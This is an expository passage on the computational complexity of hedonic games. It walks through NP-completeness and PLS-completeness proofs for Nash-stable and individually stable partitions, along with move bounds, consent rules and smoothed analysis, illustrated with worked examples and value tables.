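Their proof starts from the Exact Cover by 3 Sets problem. An instance is a collection of elements and a list of sets, each containing three of the elements. The question is whether some of the sets together contain every element exactly once. For example, if the elements are $a$ to $f$ and the sets are $abc$, $cde$ and $def$, the answer is yes, because $abc$ and $def$ together contain each element once. This problem is NP-complete in the strong sense, even if no element is in more than three sets.

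For each element $r$, the corresponding game has two agents, $\alpha_r$ and $\beta_r$, who play the run-and-chase game. For each set $s$, it has one agent $\zeta_s$, who can give the chasers in its set a reason to stop chasing. The values are as follows:

| Agent | Companion | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta_r$ | $\alpha_r$ | 16 |
| $\beta_r$ | $\zeta_s$, if $s$ contains $r$ | 13 |
| $\beta_r$ | $\beta_q$, if some set contains both $r$ and $q$ | 2 |
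| $\zeta_s$ | $\beta_r$, if $s$ contains $r$ | 1 |
| any agent | anyone not listed above for it | −42 |

Suppose this game has a Nash-stable partition. Each $\alpha_r$ must be in a coalition by itself, because it dislikes every other player. Each $\beta_r$ could therefore get a utility of 16 by joining $\alpha_r$, so its current coalition must already give it at least 16.

Without a $\zeta$ agent in its coalition, $\beta_r$ cannot get that much. The element $r$ is in at most three sets, which contain at most six other elements, so the other $\beta$ agents are worth at most $6 \times 2 = 12$ to $\beta_r$.

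Suppose $\beta_r$ shares a coalition with some $\zeta_s$. The agents that $\zeta_s$ likes are worth 3 to it in total, so it would leave any coalition that contains somebody it dislikes. The coalition can therefore contain only $\zeta_s$ and the three $\beta$ agents of its own set. $\beta_r$ gets 13 if it is the only one of these three present, 15 with one of the others, and $13 + 4 = 17$ with both. Only 17 is above 16, so $\beta_r$ stays only if all three are present.

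Every $\beta$ agent must therefore be in a complete group. Since each agent is in only one coalition, each element is in exactly one of the sets whose groups are complete, so a Nash-stable partition gives an exact cover.

Conversely, an exact cover gives a Nash-stable partition. One forms a complete group for each chosen set and leaves all the other agents alone. In the example, this produces the following partition of the 15 agents:

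| Coalition | Utility of each member | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta_a, \beta_b, \beta_c, \zeta_{abc}$ | 17 for each $\beta$, 3 for $\zeta_{abc}$ | 16 for each $\beta$, 0 for $\zeta_{abc}$ |
| $\beta_d, \beta_e, \beta_f, \zeta_{def}$ | 17 for each $\beta$, 3 for $\zeta_{def}$ | 16 for each $\beta$, 0 for $\zeta_{def}$ |
| $\zeta_{cde}$ | 0 | −42 |
| each $\alpha$ agent by itself | 0 | −42 |

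Agent $\beta_c$ also likes $\zeta_{cde}$, which is alone, but would get only 13 by joining it. If $\zeta_{cde}$ joined the second group, which has two agents it likes and two it dislikes, its utility would be $2 - 84 = -82$.

If we remove the set $def$ from the list, no exact cover exists, because no remaining set contains $f$. The game also loses the agent $\zeta_{def}$, which leaves $\alpha_f$ as the only agent that $\beta_f$ likes. Agent $\beta_f$ then follows $\alpha_f$ into any coalition it joins, so the game has no Nash-stable partition.

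The failure is less obvious if we replace $def$ with $bdf$. Every element is now in some set. But only $abc$ contains $a$, only $cde$ contains $e$ and only $bdf$ contains $f$, so a cover would need all three sets, and these overlap. In the game, this means that different groups need the same members. If $\beta_b$ is in the complete group of $abc$, then $\beta_f$ can at best be with $\zeta_{bdf}$ and $\beta_d$, which gives it 15, so it leaves to chase $\alpha_f$. If $\beta_b$ instead completes the group of $bdf$, then $\beta_a$ has the same problem.

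The translation is efficient because the game is not much larger than the puzzle. If no element is in more than three sets, there are at most as many sets as elements, so a puzzle with 300 elements becomes a game with at most 900 agents. The negative value only needs to be large enough for one disliked companion to outweigh the 3 that a $\zeta$ agent can get from the agents it likes, so −4 would work as well as −42.

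### Letting agents veto moves

A veto on joining does not make the existence question easier in general. Sung and Dimitrov prove that deciding whether an individually stable partition exists is also NP-complete in the strong sense. They use the five-agent circle instead of the run-and-chase game, because a veto on joining stabilizes the latter. Adding a suitable sixth agent can stabilize the circle.

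In this proof, an element has a separate representative for each set that contains it. For an element in three sets, Sung and Dimitrov add two copies of the five-agent circle. Each copy needs a sixth agent, so the two copies take two of the three representatives. Only one is left to join the group of its set, so no element is covered twice.

Brandt and colleagues proved that the same question is also NP-complete for contractual Nash stability, in which agents can veto departures. Their proof gives each element a copy of the four-agent game without a contractually Nash-stable partition, and adds extra copies that belong to no element. Each set has three agents, who can stabilize either the copies of the set's three elements or one extra copy. For example, with 6 elements and 3 sets, there is one extra copy. One set's agents must stabilize it, so the agents of the other two sets must stabilize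 the copies of all six elements, which they can do only if those two sets do not overlap.

### One positive and one negative value

The games in Sung and Dimitrov's proof have four different positive values. Brandt and colleagues show that deciding whether a Nash-stable partition exists is NP-complete even with only one positive and one negative value, provided that the negative value is at least as large in absolute value as the positive one. This includes games in which every value is 1 or −1, and games in which a single enemy outweighs any number of friends.

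They also prove that the problem is NP-complete when friends have priority, with values of $n$ for a friend and −1 for an enemy in a game of $n$ agents. They leave open the complexity for other pairs of values in which the positive one has the larger magnitude, such as 2 and −1.

If every value is 1 or −1, two agents can only like each other, dislike each other, or disagree, meaning that one likes the other and is disliked in return. Games without disagreements are symmetric, so they always have a Nash-stable partition. All the difficulty of deciding whether one exists therefore comes from disagreements. These games cannot have the small differences in strength that destabilize the five-agent circle.

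If agents can veto either arrivals or departures, the argument from the Deviation Lemma shows that the same games always have a stable partition. Changing only the consent rules can therefore make the existence question trivial instead of NP-complete.

Some patterns of friendship also make the question easy. One example is when each agent either likes or dislikes every other agent, and the graph with an arrow from each agent to everyone it likes has no cycle. A Nash-stable partition then exists only if the graph has no arrows. If it has arrows, some agent $v$ likes someone, but only agents who like nobody. Those agents must be alone in any stable partition, so $v$ would always want to join one of them, and that agent would then leave.

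For agents who put friends first, *Hedonic Games With Friends, Enemies, and Neutrals* (2022) extends this kind of reasoning to networks that can be made acyclic by deleting at most two arrows. Its algorithm decides in linear time whether a Nash-stable partition exists. It places agents who like nobody in coalitions of their own, determines what this implies for the agents who like them, and then checks whether the resulting partition is stable.

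### Relationships that form a tree

A hedonic game can be represented as a network that connects two agents if at least one of them has a nonzero value for the other. *Hedonic Games and Treewidth Revisited* (Hanaka and Lampis, 2022) proves that deciding whether a Nash-stable partition exists is strongly NP-complete even if this network is a star, which is a tree in which every connection involves the same central agent. By contrast, many hard network problems become easy on trees, because an algorithm can start at the tips and work inwards.

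Hanaka and Lampis start their proof from the 3-Partition problem, which is to decide whether a list of numbers can be divided into groups of three with equal sums. For example, the numbers 26, 30, 33, 34, 37 and 40 add up to 200, so each of the two groups must add up to 100. The game has an agent for each number and two more agents, which we call anchors. The agent at the centre of the star, which they call a stalker, also has a helper.

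| Agent | Companion | Value |
|---|---|---|
| stalker | helper | 100 |
| stalker | each anchor | 200 |
| stalker | each number agent | minus its number |
| helper | stalker | 1 |
| each anchor and number agent | stalker | −1 |

All other values are 0. In a Nash-stable partition, the helper is in the stalker's coalition, because it would otherwise gain 1 by joining. The anchors and number agents are in other coalitions, because any of them would leave a coalition that contained the stalker. The stalker therefore has a utility of 100, and the partition is stable only if the stalker could not get more than 100 by joining another coalition.

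Together, the two anchors and six number agents are worth $400 - 200 = 200$ to the stalker. Only a coalition with an anchor can have a positive value for the stalker, so there are at most two such coalitions. If neither is worth more than 100, both must be worth exactly 100 and together include every number agent. Each anchor is then in a coalition with agents whose numbers add up to 100, such as 26, 34 and 40 for one and 30, 33 and 37 for the other. If 34 and 30 changed places, the first coalition would be worth $200 - 96 = 104$, and the stalker would leave its helper to join it.

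A tree has no cycles, so a game on a tree always satisfies the part of the test for rescaled symmetry that compares products around a cycle. Such a game therefore has a Nash-stable partition if the two values in each pair are both positive, both negative or both zero. In the star, only the stalker and the anchors violate this condition, so their relationships cause the difficulty.

The stalker also has to have many relationships. The problem becomes easier if the network is close to a tree and no agent has more than a few connections. Treewidth measures how close a network is to a tree, with a value of 1 for trees and higher values for more tangled networks. For a network of treewidth $t$ in which no agent has more than $\Delta$ connections, Hanaka and Lampis give an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of agents, multiplied by

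$$(\Delta t)^{O(\Delta t)}.$$

The exponent grows in proportion to $\Delta t$, so if both $\Delta$ and $t$ are bounded, the factor is bounded and the algorithm runs in polynomial time.

The algorithm gives each coalition a colour, and coalitions can share a colour if they are far enough apart in the network. Each agent is then connected to at most one coalition of each colour, so it can compare its options by looking only at its neighbours' colours. Hanaka and Lampis show that $t\Delta$ colours are enough if the algorithm never has to consider more than $t$ agents together. The algorithm therefore never has to track all the coalitions at once.

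Dominik Peters had claimed a better dependence on treewidth for an algorithm he published in 2016, but Hanaka and Lampis found a gap in it. The algorithm recorded only which directly connected agents shared a coalition. An agent's best move can also depend on whether two of its neighbours share a coalition when they are not connected to each other.

Hanaka and Lampis also prove that no algorithm can do much better than theirs, assuming the exponential time hypothesis. This hypothesis is stronger than the assumption that P and NP differ, and it implies that certain logic puzzles require exponential time. The running time is long partly because there are many possible coalitions. An agent's $\Delta$ neighbours can split up in roughly $\Delta^\Delta$ ways, compared with $2^\Delta$ if there were only two coalitions to choose from.

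On tree-like networks, it also helps to require that the members of each coalition be connected to one another through other members. In the star, agents could then be together only if the stalker was with them, so the number agents could not form their groups. For networks of bounded treewidth, Hanaka and Lampis give an algorithm that decides in polynomial time whether a connected Nash-stable partition exists, as long as the values are not too large. The algorithm works through the network piece by piece. Once it has passed all the members of a connected coalition, no agent further along can belong to that coalition.

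### What the result rules out

Deciding whether an additively separable game has a Nash-stable partition is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it for every such game unless P equals NP. Symmetry and rescaled symmetry are quick to check and each guarantee a Nash-stable partition, but some games with neither property also have one. There is probably no quick-to-check condition that holds for exactly the games with a Nash-stable partition, because checking it would solve an NP-complete problem.

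A similar limit applies to proofs that a game has no Nash-stable partition. Some games have short proofs. In the game without the set $def$, pointing to $\alpha_f$ and $\beta_f$ is enough, and checking two cases settles the five-agent circle. But if every game without a Nash-stable partition had a proof of this that a computer could check in polynomial time, NP would equal coNP, the class of problems whose no-answers have such proofs. Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ. So although an organizer who has a stable partition can prove that one exists by showing it, there may be no short way to prove that a game has none.

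NP-completeness concerns the hardest games, and games that arise in practice may be much easier. In *Precise Complexity of the Core in Dichotomous and Additive Hedonic Games*, Peters expects that general-purpose solvers can handle many practical cases of Nash stability. These programs search for solutions that satisfy logical or numerical constraints, and often solve large instances of NP-complete problems.

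Nash stability is easy to write in the form that integer-programming solvers need. Let $x_{ij}$ be 1 if agents $i$ and $j$ share a coalition and 0 if they do not. For every three agents, one requires $x_{ij} + x_{jk} - x_{ik} \leq 1$, so that if $i$ is with $j$ and $j$ is with $k$, then $i$ is also with $k$. For every two agents $i$ and $k$, stability requires

$$\sum_{j \neq i} v_i(j)\,x_{ij} \;\geq\; v_i(k) + \sum_{j \neq i,k} v_i(j)\,x_{kj}.$$

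The left-hand side is $i$'s utility, and the right-hand side is what $i$ would get in $k$'s coalition. If $i$ and $k$ are already together, the two sides are equal. One more constraint for each agent requires its utility to be nonnegative. The 15-agent game with the sets $abc$, $cde$ and $def$ has 105 unknowns, 225 stability constraints and 1,365 constraints that keep the coalitions consistent.

*Boolean Hedonic Games* (2015) studies games in which each agent has a goal, written as a logical formula, and cares only whether its coalition satisfies that goal. A partition is Nash-stable if no agent with an unsatisfied goal could satisfy it by moving. This condition can itself be written as a logical formula, so a SAT solver, a program that looks for ways to make a formula true, can list all the Nash-stable partitions.

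Which games are typical depends on where the values come from. Almost all large games in Bullinger and Kraiczy's random model with values that average zero have no Nash-stable partition, although Bullinger and Kraiczy remark that many known games without a stable partition look unrealistic and delicately designed. A program that always answered "no" would rarely be wrong about these large random games, but it would not prove anything about a particular one.

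### The core is harder

Deciding whether a core-stable partition exists is harder still. Testing a partition for core stability requires considering every group that might leave together, and 100 agents can form about $10^{30}$ groups. A group that wants to leave proves that a partition is not core-stable, but there may be no short proof that a partition is core-stable, so the partition alone is not a proof of existence that a computer can quickly check.

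The question therefore has two layers, since it asks whether there is a partition for which every possible group has at least one member who does not want to join it. Problems of this form make up a class called $\Sigma_2^p$, which contains NP and is probably larger. Gerhard Woeginger proved that core existence in additively separable games is among the hardest problems in this class.

Peters extended the result to symmetric games in which each agent has a nonzero value for at most ten others. Symmetric games always have a Nash-stable partition, so deciding whether one exists is trivial, but symmetry does not make the same question easier for the core. Peters expects that a program looking for a core-stable partition would have to call a solver exponentially many times.

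### Hard questions about symmetric games

Symmetric games always have a Nash-stable partition, but not always one with a given additional property. For example, if no value is negative, the grand coalition is Nash-stable, but there may be no stable partition into more than one coalition. Olsen proved that deciding whether such a partition exists is NP-complete for symmetric games without negative values. The result also holds for individual stability, because no agent in these games objects to a newcomer.

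Olsen (2009), in *Nash Stability in Additively Separable Hedonic Games and Community Structures*, connects this question to the search for communities in networks. Suppose two people value each other at 1 if they are friends and at 0 otherwise. In a Nash-stable partition, nobody has more friends in another group than in their own, which is one reasonable definition of a community. If a single friendship links two groups of three mutual friends, keeping the groups separate is stable, because the two people in that friendship each have two friends in their own group and one in the other. But if five people are all friends with a sixth and not with one another, each of the five wants to be in the sixth's group, so only the grand coalition is stable.

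The potential $\Phi$ does not settle this question. In a game without negative values, the grand coalition has the highest possible $\Phi$. A stable division is another local maximum, and agents who move one at a time may reach the grand coalition without forming that division.

Suppose the agents in a symmetric game form a Nash-stable partition, and then two of them change their value for each other. The new game also has a Nash-stable partition, but reorganizing everybody may be impractical. In *Stability Under Valuation Updates in Coalition Formation*, Frank, Novaković and Romen (2026) ask whether moving at most $k$ agents can restore stability. They prove that deciding this is NP-complete for symmetric and asymmetric games, even if all values are 1 or −1.

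Their construction is easiest to follow with values of 1, 0 and −1, for which they also prove hardness. It uses a covering puzzle in which the chosen sets may overlap, and the aim is to cover all the elements with as few sets as possible. With the elements $a$ to $f$ and the sets $abc$, $cde$ and $def$, the smallest cover has two sets. The game has an agent for each element, an agent for each set, two agents $z_1$ and $z_2$, and a crowd of 12 others. The symmetric values are:

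| Pair | Value to each of the two |
|---|---|
| $z_1$ and any element agent | 1 |
| $z_1$ and any member of the crowd | 1 |
| $z_1$ and $z_2$ | 1, later −1 |
| $z_2$ and any element or set agent | −1 |
| a set agent and any element in its set | −1 |
| all other pairs | 0 |

At first, the crowd is with $z_1$ and $z_2$, and all the element and set agents are alone. The element agents like $z_1$ but dislike $z_2$ just as much, so none of them gains by joining. Then the value between $z_1$ and $z_2$ drops to −1, and $z_2$ wants to leave. Once $z_2$ leaves, all six element agents want to join $z_1$.

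If all six element agents join the large coalition, the agents reach a stable partition after seven moves, counting the departure of $z_2$. Three moves are enough if the agents for $abc$ and $def$ join instead. Every element agent outside then likes one member of the large coalition and dislikes another, so it no longer gains by joining. The two set agents have a utility of 0 there and no reason to leave. In general, the minimum number of moves needed to restore stability is one more than the number of sets in the smallest cover, so finding the nearest stable partition is as hard as finding the smallest cover. Selfish moves do not solve this problem, because the element agents gain by joining and the set agents do not. In asymmetric games, it is also NP-hard to decide whether the agents' own moves can reach a stable partition within a given number of steps.

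The difficulty depends on how many agents may move. At most $n^{2k}$ partitions are reachable in $k$ moves, so for a fixed $k$ an algorithm can check them all in polynomial time, though this quickly becomes impractical as $k$ grows.

Stability can be much easier to restore when coalitions can veto moves. Frank and colleagues consider symmetric games in which no value is zero and the value of one pair changes. If a move needs the consent of both affected coalitions, stability can always be restored by moving at most three agents. If only the coalition that an agent leaves has a veto, four moves are enough, provided all negative values are the same. In both cases, a polynomial-time algorithm finds the new partition.

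## The complexity of finding a Nash-stable partition in symmetric games

Restoring stability after a small change presupposes that the agents started with a stable partition. Every symmetric game has one, but the proof shows only that agents who keep making Nash deviations eventually stop. Fifty agents have about $10^{47}$ partitions, and the proof does not rule out that they pass through a great many of these before stopping.

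A symmetric game always has a Nash-stable partition, so the yes-or-no question of whether one exists is trivial. NP-completeness concerns yes-or-no questions, so it is the wrong measure of how hard it is to find a stable partition. Finding one is a total search problem, which *PLS-completeness of string permutations* (2025) defines as a problem that always has a solution. Such problems have their own complexity classes.

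### Local search and the class PLS

David Johnson, Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis introduced the class PLS, short for polynomial local search, in 1988. A problem in PLS has a finite set of candidate solutions. Each candidate has a score and a set of neighbours, and the task is to find a local optimum, a candidate with no better neighbour. An algorithm must be able to produce a starting candidate, compute a candidate's score, and either find a better neighbour or establish that there is none, all in polynomial time.

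Finding a Nash-stable partition in a symmetric game fits this description. The candidates are the partitions, the score is the potential $\Phi$, and two partitions are neighbours if moving one agent turns one into the other. The search can start with every agent alone, and finding a Nash deviation is quick, so only the number of moves can make the search slow.

A problem in PLS is PLS-complete if every other problem in PLS reduces to it. Such a reduction translates an instance of the old problem into an instance of the new one, and any local optimum of the new instance back into a local optimum of the old one. A polynomial-time algorithm for one PLS-complete problem would therefore let us solve every problem in PLS in polynomial time. The original example is CircuitFlip. Given a logical circuit with $n$ input bits and $n$ output bits, the task is to find an input for which flipping any single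 input bit does not increase the output, read as a binary number.

A PLS problem is very unlikely to be NP-hard. Suppose we could answer any question in NP, such as whether a covering puzzle has a solution, by translating it into a symmetric game and reading the answer off a Nash-stable partition. Then for every puzzle without a solution, the stable partition would be a short proof that none exists, because anyone could check that the partition is stable and read off the answer "no". NP would then equal coNP, which is unlikely. The argument requires every game to have a stable partition, so it does not apply to asymmetric games.

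PLS-complete problems are probably still hard. Gairing and Savani point out that a fast algorithm for one of them would also solve simple stochastic games, a type of two-player game with chance moves for which researchers had long sought a fast algorithm.

### Forcing the agents into two coalitions

Gairing and Savani prove that finding a Nash-stable partition in a symmetric additively separable game is PLS-complete. They start from party affiliation games, which have two sides. Alejandro Schäffer and Mihalis Yannakakis had shown in 1991 that finding a stable outcome in these games is PLS-complete, even if all the values are negative. With negative values, this is the same as local max-cut, the problem of dividing a weighted network into two parts so that moving any one node to the other part cannot increase the total weight of the connections between the parts.

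In a hedonic game with only negative values, everyone can simply be alone. The reduction therefore has to stop the agents from forming more than two coalitions. Gairing and Savani do this by adding two agents, which they call supernodes:

| Pair | Value to each of the two |
|---|---|
| the two supernodes | $-M$ |
| a supernode and an original agent | $W$ |
| two original agents | as in the party affiliation game |

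Here $W$ is larger than the sum of the absolute values of all the original relationships, and $M$ is larger than $W$ times the number of original agents.

In a Nash-stable partition, the two supernodes must be in different coalitions. If they were together, each would get $-M$ from the other and at most $W$ from each original agent, for a negative total, so either would rather be alone.

Every original agent must also be in a coalition with a supernode. An agent without one could gain $W$ by joining a supernode's coalition. The change of companions would lower its utility by at most the sum of the absolute values of its relationships with other original agents, which is less than $W$.

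So there are exactly two coalitions, and an original agent gets $W$ from the supernode in either one. Its choice between them depends only on the original values, as in the party affiliation game. Removing the supernodes from a Nash-stable partition therefore leaves a stable outcome of that game. Conversely, adding one supernode to each side of any stable outcome gives a Nash-stable partition. The supernodes will not move, because each has a utility of at least zero and would have negative utility if it joined the other.

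For example, suppose $x$ and $y$ value each other at −3, $y$ and $z$ at −2, and $x$ and $z$ at −1. The absolute values add up to 6, so $W = 7$ and $M = 22$ are large enough. With supernodes $s$ and $t$, the partition $\{s,x,z\},\{t,y\}$ is Nash-stable:

| Agent | Utility now | In the other coalition | Alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| $y$ | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| $z$ | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| $s$ | 14 | −15 | 0 |
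| $t$ | 7 | −8 | 0 |

Without the supernodes, this is the only stable way to divide the three agents between two parties.

Finding a Nash-stable partition is at least as hard in any class of games that contains the symmetric ones, such as the subset-neutral games. The problem can also stay hard when fewer coalitions are allowed. *Hedonic Games with Graph-Restricted Communication* (Igarashi and Elkind, 2016) studies games in which the members of a coalition must be connected to one another in a communication network, and shows that the problem stays PLS-complete for symmetric games even if the network is a star. Every coalition of two or more agents then contains the central agent, so each of the others can only be with the central agent or alone, and the problem is again hard with just these two options per agent.

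### A bound on the number of moves

Many symmetric games are nevertheless easy. Suppose all values are whole numbers between $-V$ and $V$. There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of agents, so $\Phi$ always lies between $-n(n-1)V/2$ and $n(n-1)V/2$. A Nash deviation raises $\Phi$ by the mover's gain, which is a whole number and therefore at least 1. The agents can make at most

$$n(n-1)V$$

moves, whatever order they move in. If they all start alone, $\Phi$ starts at 0 and the limit is half as large.

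If all values are 1 or −1, the agents reach a stable partition after at most $n(n-1)$ moves, or 9,900 moves for 100 agents. Without symmetry, deciding whether a game with these values has a Nash-stable partition is NP-complete. Sung and Dimitrov's hardness proof for games without symmetry uses values between −42 and 16. In a symmetric game with whole-number values in that range, the agents reach a stable partition after at most $29n(n-1)$ moves.

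Hard symmetric games therefore need values that grow faster than any fixed power of $n$. Such values do not make the game's description very long, because a number as large as $2^n$ takes only about $n$ binary digits to write, but the limit on the number of moves grows with the number itself. Boodaghians, Kulkarni and Mehta (2018), in *Smoothed Efficient Algorithms and Reductions for Network Coordination Games*, make the same point about local max-cut and take it as a sign that any given instance has many easy instances near it.

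A hard game also needs many different values. If only $k$ different nonzero values occur, $\Phi$ depends only on how many pairs of each value are together. It can then take at most

$$\left(\frac{n(n-1)}{2} + 1\right)^{k}$$

different values. Since $\Phi$ rises with every move, the number of moves is below this limit however large the values are. For 100 agents and two values, the limit is about 24.5 million.

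### Exponentially long sequences of moves

When the values are large and varied, the agents may need exponentially many moves. *Superpolynomial smoothed complexity of 3-FLIP in Local Max-Cut* (Michel and Scott, 2023) gives an example for local max-cut, which we can read as a party affiliation game.

Most of the agents are in chains of eight, stacked in levels. Neighbours in a chain dislike each other and start on opposite sides. If the first agent in a chain switches, it joins the second agent's side. The second agent's dislike of the first outweighs all its other relationships combined, so it switches too. This gives the first agent in the chain below a reason to switch, and the rest of that chain follows.

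The third agent in the upper chain dislikes the second and the fourth equally. One of them is now on each side, so the third agent has no reason to move until the last agent of the lower chain switches. It values that last agent at only 1, but this is enough to break the tie, so it moves. The fourth agent moves next and sets off the lower chain again. The sixth agent sets it off a third time.

One run through a chain thus takes eight moves plus three runs through the chain below. At the bottom is a pair of agents who need two moves, so $k$ chains above them lead to

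$$6 \cdot 3^k - 4$$

moves. Two further agents give the top chain a reason to start. With 20 chains, there are 164 agents and about 21 billion moves. At every step exactly one agent wants to move, so there is no shorter route. Adding two supernodes turns this into a hedonic game with 166 agents and a sequence of the same length.

The example also shows why the numbers are so large. Agents in an upper chain must ignore the lower chain unless they are otherwise indifferent, so the values grow by a factor of about eight with each level. With 20 chains, the values in the party affiliation game range in size from 1 to $2^{64}$.

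PLS-completeness and long sequences are separate obstacles. PLS-completeness suggests that no algorithm is fast on all instances, while a long sequence only affects agents who improve step by step. Schäffer and Yannakakis connected the two by defining tight reductions, which carry exponentially long sequences over from one problem to another. But *Exponential Local Search in Bounded-Occurrence MAX-CSP* (Heimann, Hoang and Hougardy, 2026) shows that a problem can have long sequences and still be easy. In its example, $2n+1$ variables stand in a row, each takes one of five values, and the score depends only on the first variable and on pairs of neighbours. From a certain starting point, local search needs exactly $2^{n+3} - 7$ steps, each of which raises the score by 1. With 41 variables, this is more than eight million steps. An algorithm that works along the row and stores the best score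 so far for each value of the latest variable still finds a global optimum quickly.

Predicting where a particular search will end can be harder than finding some local optimum. *PLS-completeness of string permutations* reports that, for CircuitFlip, finding the solution a search reaches from a given start is PSPACE-complete if the search always moves to the best neighbour. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and it contains all of NP.

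In local max-cut, the difficulty also depends on how many relationships each agent has. Heimann and colleagues summarize what is known. If nobody has more than three, every sequence of improving moves has length at most about $n^2$. With four, every sequence from certain starting points is exponentially long, but it is still open whether the problem is PLS-complete. With five, it is PLS-complete, as Elsässer and Tscheuschner (2010) proved in *Settling the complexity of local max-cut (almost) completely*. These hardness results do not carry over to hedonic games with few relationships per agent, because each supernode has a relationship with everybody. Giannakopoulos, Grosz and Melissourgos (2022), in *On the Smoothed Complexity of Combinatorial Local Search*, describe the complexity of that case as open.

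### Consent rules that make the problem easier

Consent rules only remove moves, so they cannot make a stable partition harder to find. Gairing and Savani examine how much easier these rules make the search. Besides vetoes, they consider votes, in which a fixed share of the members who are not indifferent must agree. They also consider a rule we call the sum rule, under which a coalition admits an agent if its members' values for that agent add up to at least zero, and lets the agent leave if they add up to at most zero.

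| Leaving | Entering: free | Entering: sum rule | Entering: veto | Entering: vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | PLS-complete | PLS-complete | PLS-complete | PLS-complete |
| Sum rule | PLS-complete | PLS-complete | polynomial | open |
| Veto | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| Vote | open | open | polynomial | polynomial if both thresholds are at least 1/2 and one is higher |

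Finding a Nash-stable partition in a symmetric game is PLS-complete. Finding an individually stable partition, where a coalition's members can veto a player's entry but not departure, is also PLS-complete. A contractually individually stable partition, where members can veto both, can be found in polynomial time.

The first two columns agree because the sum rule for newcomers makes no difference in a symmetric game. The members' values for a newcomer add up to the newcomer's own utility, so the rule only blocks moves that would leave the newcomer with negative utility, and a player considering such a move would do better still by being alone.

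Finding a stable partition is easy when agents can veto the departure of anyone they like. Suppose an agent joins a coalition containing someone it likes. Because preferences are symmetric, that member likes it back, so each will veto the other's departure and neither will move again. An agent that likes nobody in the coalition it wants to join does at least as well alone, so it can go off alone instead, which it needs to do at most once. Each agent therefore moves at most twice, and the agents reach a stable partition within $2n$ moves.

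A veto on entering does not make the problem easy by itself, because an agent can still abandon its friends, but it does in combination with any of the restrictions on leaving. If the agents start alone and can veto newcomers, nobody ever shares a coalition with an enemy. Once an agent has joined a coalition, its companions' values for it add up to more than zero and none of them wants it to leave, so it has to stay, and each agent therefore moves at most once.

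When both coalitions vote, one can count relationships instead of adding up their values, using the number of pairs of friends who are together minus the number of pairs of enemies who are together. If both thresholds are at least one half, a mover leaves at least as many enemies as friends and joins at least as many friends as enemies. If one threshold is also higher than one half, one of these comparisons is strict, so this difference rises by at least 1 with every move. With $m$ relationships, it lies between $-m$ and $m$, so there are at most $2m$ moves. All three arguments bound the number of moves regardless of how large the values are.

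Gairing and Savani show that the problem is still PLS-complete under the sum rule for both entering and leaving, although this looks almost as restrictive, since an agent may only leave a coalition in which its own utility is zero or less. They again add two supernodes to a game in which the original agents dislike one another, but now each agent values each supernode at half the sum of its own dislikes, plus 1/4. In the example with $x$, $y$ and $z$, agent $y$ has dislikes of 3 and 2, so each supernode is worth 2.75 to it. If $y$ is with $x$ while $z$ is on the other side, its utility is −0.25 and it may leave. If it is with $z$ instead, its utility is 0.75 and it must stay. An agent's utility is negative exactly when it would prefer the other side, so the rule never blocks a move that the agent would make in the original game.

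The proof for individual stability took more work because a single member who dislikes an agent can veto its entry, whereas in a party affiliation game a dislike is only one consideration among several. Gairing and Savani first prove that party affiliation games remain PLS-complete if each agent dislikes at most one other. They then replace each dislike with a group of helper agents who can block the two agents concerned. In a stable partition, the helpers block both agents unless at least one of them would gain by switching sides in the original game, in which case they leave one such agent free to switch.

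This construction needs five coalitions. If at most two coalitions may form, an individually stable partition is easy to find. One first places the agents who have enemies so that each has an enemy in the other coalition who vetoes any switch. A standard minimum-cut algorithm then finds the best place for the remaining agents, who dislike nobody. The complexity with a limit of three or four coalitions is open. If coalitions must be connected in a communication network without cycles, an algorithm by Igarashi and Elkind finds an individually stable partition in polynomial time, even if the preferences are neither symmetric nor additive.

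As of late 2026, it appears to be still open how hard it is to find a stable partition when agents can enter coalitions freely but need a vote to leave. The usual proof method fails because two agents who like each other can form a coalition that neither may leave, so supernodes cannot force all agents into two coalitions. Gairing and Savani show that the problem is PLS-complete for every voting threshold short of unanimity if the rules limit the number of coalitions to a constant of two or more.

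### Small random changes in the values

The example with 21 billion moves depends on very precise values. If we divide them all by the largest, so that they lie between −1 and 1, the smallest is about $5 \times 10^{-20}$ in size. An error of one part in a billion in the larger values would be far greater than this smallest value.

Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced smoothed analysis to explain a similar puzzle: why the simplex algorithm for linear programming is fast in practice even though it can take exponential time. In smoothed analysis, an adversary chooses the input, random noise slightly changes its numbers, and one measures how long the algorithm takes on the result. For a symmetric hedonic game, this means that each relationship has an independent random value between −1 and 1, with probability density at most $\phi$. If $\phi = 1/2$, every value is uniformly random. A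 larger $\phi$ lets the adversary set the values more precisely. For example, noise spread evenly over an interval of width 0.01 corresponds to $\phi = 100$.

Noise helps because it makes tiny gains unlikely. Suppose there are $m$ relationships in total and no agent has more than $\Delta$. When an agent moves, it gains the value of each relationship in its new coalition, loses the value of each one in its old coalition, and is unaffected by the rest. There are thus at most $3^\Delta$ possible formulas for its gain, and at most $n3^\Delta$ for all agents together. The probability that a given formula yields a positive gain of at most $\varepsilon$ is at most $\phi\varepsilon$. If we choose $\varepsilon = 1/(100\,\phi n 3^\Delta)$, then with a probability of at least 99% every Nash deviation gains more than $\varepsilon$. Since $\Phi$ can rise by at most $m$ in total, the agents then make at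 most

$$100\,\phi\, m\, n\, 3^\Delta$$

moves. Giannakopoulos and colleagues prove a bound on the expected number of moves, which is at most proportional to $3^\Delta n m^2 \phi$ from any starting partition and in any order of moves. This is polynomial in $n$ and $\phi$ if $\Delta$ grows no faster than $\log n$. If everybody has an opinion of everybody else, $\Delta$ is $n-1$ and the bound is exponential.

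Researchers have gone further with local max-cut. Michael Etscheid and Heiko Röglin considered long stretches of moves instead of single ones. If an agent switches sides twice, its relationships with agents that stayed put in the meantime cancel out of the sum of its two gains, so far fewer formulas matter. This gave a bound of $\phi n^{O(\log n)}$ for any network, which is more than polynomial but much less than exponential. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Smoothed complexity of local Max-Cut and binary Max-CSP*, improved it by picking out suitable moves from a stretch instead of using an unbroken part of it. Their bound still appears to be the best for arbitrary networks:

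$$\phi\, n^{O(\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

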